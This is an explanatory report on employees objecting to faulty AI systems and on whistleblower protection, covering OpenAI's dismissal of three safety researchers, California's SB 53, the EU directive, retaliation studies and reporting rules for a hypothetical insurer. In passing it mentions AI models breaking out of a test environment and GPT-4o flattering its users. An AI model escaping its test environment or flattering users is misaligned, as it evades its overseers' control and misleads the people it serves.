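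Employees still have concerns about the department's software. Representative Nikki Budzinski said some had told her that claims technologies were producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). They may have thought telling a member of Congress would work better than telling a manager, or they may have told both.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

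In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on October 1, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

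Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes different events for each of them.

OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR but gave him no details. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

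Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

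OpenAI disputed the researchers' account, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had violated "clear policies" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) describes the same disagreement.

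Both sides agree that OpenAI's stated reason was mishandling information. They disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether the three researchers broke them, and whether their views on safety influenced the decision. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled. The researchers also denied leaking to the news site The Information and said nobody had asked them about a rumored memo to the board.

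The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material with outsiders. The company's explanation looks weak if those with no record of objecting kept their jobs, and much stronger if it has fired salespeople and engineers for the same thing. An outside reviewer could check this without publishing any secrets.

In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, and said he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said he had removed sensitive details from a planning document and shared it with three outside researchers for comment, which he considered normal practice. He also said OpenAI was unhappy about a memo he had sent to the board on the company's weak security. OpenAI denied firing him for raising security concerns. Two and a half years later, its safety staff apparently still disagreed with the company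 about what they could show to outside experts.

### How unclear rules silence colleagues

Firms have secrets worth protecting. An insurer holds its customers' medical records. An AI company that explains exactly how its models broke out of a test environment may help someone repeat the attack. A firm can also lose its legal rights in a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to protect it. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. If a firm let every employee decide what to share, it would soon lose most of its valuable secrets.

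Korbak and colleagues wrote that after their dismissals "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." That could be true even if OpenAI was right to fire the three of them, because other employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell whether they are breaking it themselves.

Suppose a safety researcher plans 50 conversations with outside experts in a year, and the firm would approve of them all. If the researcher thinks each one has a 0.5% chance of later being treated as grounds for dismissal, the perceived risk over the year is about 22%. Few people would accept that, so the researcher will probably cancel most of the conversations. If a written rule makes 45 of them clearly safe, the perceived risk from the other five is about 2.5%.

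So a firm can greatly reduce the fear without relaxing its rules. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss three people's dismissals, but it could publish the rule and some examples of what it allows. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Employees could talk to an evaluator who had that access with much less risk.

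Objecting as a group also protects people, because a company can fire three employees much more easily than hundreds. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. But a petition suits a broad concern about strategy better than a specific warning that only a few people know enough to give.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect particular people who report particular things to particular recipients. The following laws are the most relevant to AI.

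| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks; breaches of the act | In force since January 1 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, through the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff, at firms that build or use AI | Breaches of the AI Act | In force for the AI Act since August 2, though many duties start later |
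| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill in Congress |
| US federal employees' whistleblower law | Most civil servants | Breaches of law, gross mismanagement and some other abuses | In force |

SB 53's protections are narrow. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It probably would not have protected the OpenAI employees who thought GPT-4o flattered its users too much.

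The act also protects employees only when they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't cover reports to an outside nonprofit such as METR. Even if SB 53 covered Korbak and Balesni, it would do little to help them in a dispute about what they had told other organizations.

SB 53 is more demanding about reporting inside the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let covered employees report anonymously, update the person every month on the investigation, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. These duties help employees who think reporting is futile as well as those who are afraid to report, because an employee who gets monthly updates knows that someone has read the report.

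The EU directive covers far more people. A worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe the report is true, and can go straight to a public authority. If the employer then punishes the worker, the employer has to prove it had another reason. The worker can generally go to the press only after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation. But the directive protects reports of breaches, and the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Someone who reports today that a bank's credit-scoring model has no proper human oversight may be describing something that isn't yet illegal under the act.

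The American bill would fill a larger gap because it covers dangers that aren't illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. If the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using contracts that ban criticism over safety, to set up anonymous reporting, and to accept public disclosure when other routes had failed.

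Federal rules already limited confidentiality agreements before SB 53. Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has barred firms from using them to stop people from contacting it. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 added a ban on company rules and contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. None of these laws and rules gives employees a general right to tell journalists about a product's poor quality.

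The invented insurer's reviewers would get little help from any of these laws if they reported a model that was lawful but inaccurate. Private employers in nearly every American state can fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the law generally doesn't forbid firing someone for saying that a model is wrong 5% of the time. Oguntade could go to court only because he worked for the government, where employees can report gross mismanagement.

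A reviewer can sometimes connect the inaccuracy to a breach of law. An insurer that keeps denying valid claims after learning of the problem may be violating its state's rules on fair claims handling, and many states protect employees who report violations. If the insurer is billing a government program, federal fraud law may apply. In Europe, reviewers might be able to report a breach of data protection law, which the directive also covers. American employees who aren't supervisors also have some protection when they act together over working conditions. Reviewers who jointly complain that a quota leaves them no time to read files are therefore better protected than a single reviewer who complains only about how the insurer treats patients.

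### How common retaliation is

Estimates of retaliation vary widely. Among American workers who reported misconduct, the share who said they suffered retaliation was 22% in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, according to surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit. Some of the rise probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions and respondents, since employers can't have become that much worse in seven years. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats.

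The figures are worse for major scandals. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had been fired, pushed into resigning or given substantially different duties. These employees had accused their firms of serious fraud, so a reviewer who disputes a few claims should expect far less risk. The rate of retaliation for objecting to AI outputs is unknown.

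Some evidence suggests that people report more when they have less to lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more complaints to workplace safety regulators when unemployment benefits became more generous, presumably because losing a job would hurt less. Financial rewards may also encourage reporting. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

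More protection can also lead to more false reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) ran a laboratory experiment in which people played managers, employees and prosecutors. When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe that something was wrong, they made more true reports and more false ones. The prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against wrongdoing. Protecting employees only when the facts supported their reports reduced the problem. But that rule would be hard on the insurer's reviewers, who usually can't know whether they have found a pattern until someone rechecks more claims. The insurer could instead protect any honest objection that gives a claim number and a reason.

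Legal protection is also slow. The Federal Circuit let Oguntade's appeal proceed more than five years after he lost his job. Someone deciding whether to speak will give less weight to a remedy that is years away, even if it is likely to succeed. A firm that wants to hear objections therefore has to offer a faster remedy than a lawsuit.

### What to settle before anyone objects

The insurer should start by writing down what employees may share, with whom, and who can approve it.

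| Information | Who may receive it | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates and wrong decisions, without customers' details | The software supplier and outside auditors | None |
| Customers' files | Auditors under contract | Chief risk officer, within two working days |
| Security weaknesses | Named contacts at the supplier | Head of security, the same day |
| Suspected breaches of law | Regulators and the employee's own lawyer | None |

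Deadlines for approval matter because an employee who waits a month for permission may give up or go ahead without it. Approvals should be in writing, and if the rules later change, the firm shouldn't treat what it already approved as misconduct. Where no rule exists yet, as in the METR investigation, the firm should name someone who can answer questions the same day and keep a record of the answers.

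Reviewers also need a second person to tell when their own manager is the obstacle. At the insurer this could be the chief risk officer, with a named board member as a backup for complaints about that officer. One well-known alternative is better than several, since Boeing's employees were confused by the number of channels they had. The insurer could borrow the EU directive's seven-day deadline for acknowledging a report. The directive also gives firms about three months to answer the employee, which is too long for a model that makes 10,000 decisions a month. Two weeks would be more sensible.

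Finally, someone outside the department should review any dismissal that follows an objection before the dismissal takes effect. The insurer's reviewers raise 195 objections a month, or nearly five each, so almost any reviewer it dismisses will have objected recently. Reviewing every dismissal in the department is therefore simplest, and will take a few days if there are two a year.

The reviewer should ask whether the rule was written down before the employee broke it, whether others broke it and kept their jobs, and whether the objection was about the manager asking for the dismissal. Oguntade's removal would have raised obvious questions, because he had a good rating and the official who recommended removing him had received his complaint a few weeks earlier. The department might have had good answers, but it would have had to give them in July 2021. If an employee has leaked customers'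 files, the review will confirm it quickly, and the firm can suspend the person's access in the meantime.

The board should also compare how often objectors and other reviewers leave, counting both resignations and firings. Suppose five of the 40 reviewers reported a pattern of errors last year and three of them have left, compared with four of the other 35. If objecting made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that three or more of the seven who left were objectors. That would be a good reason for a board member to call the three and ask why they left, though it wouldn't prove retaliation, since people who are about to quit may speak more freely.
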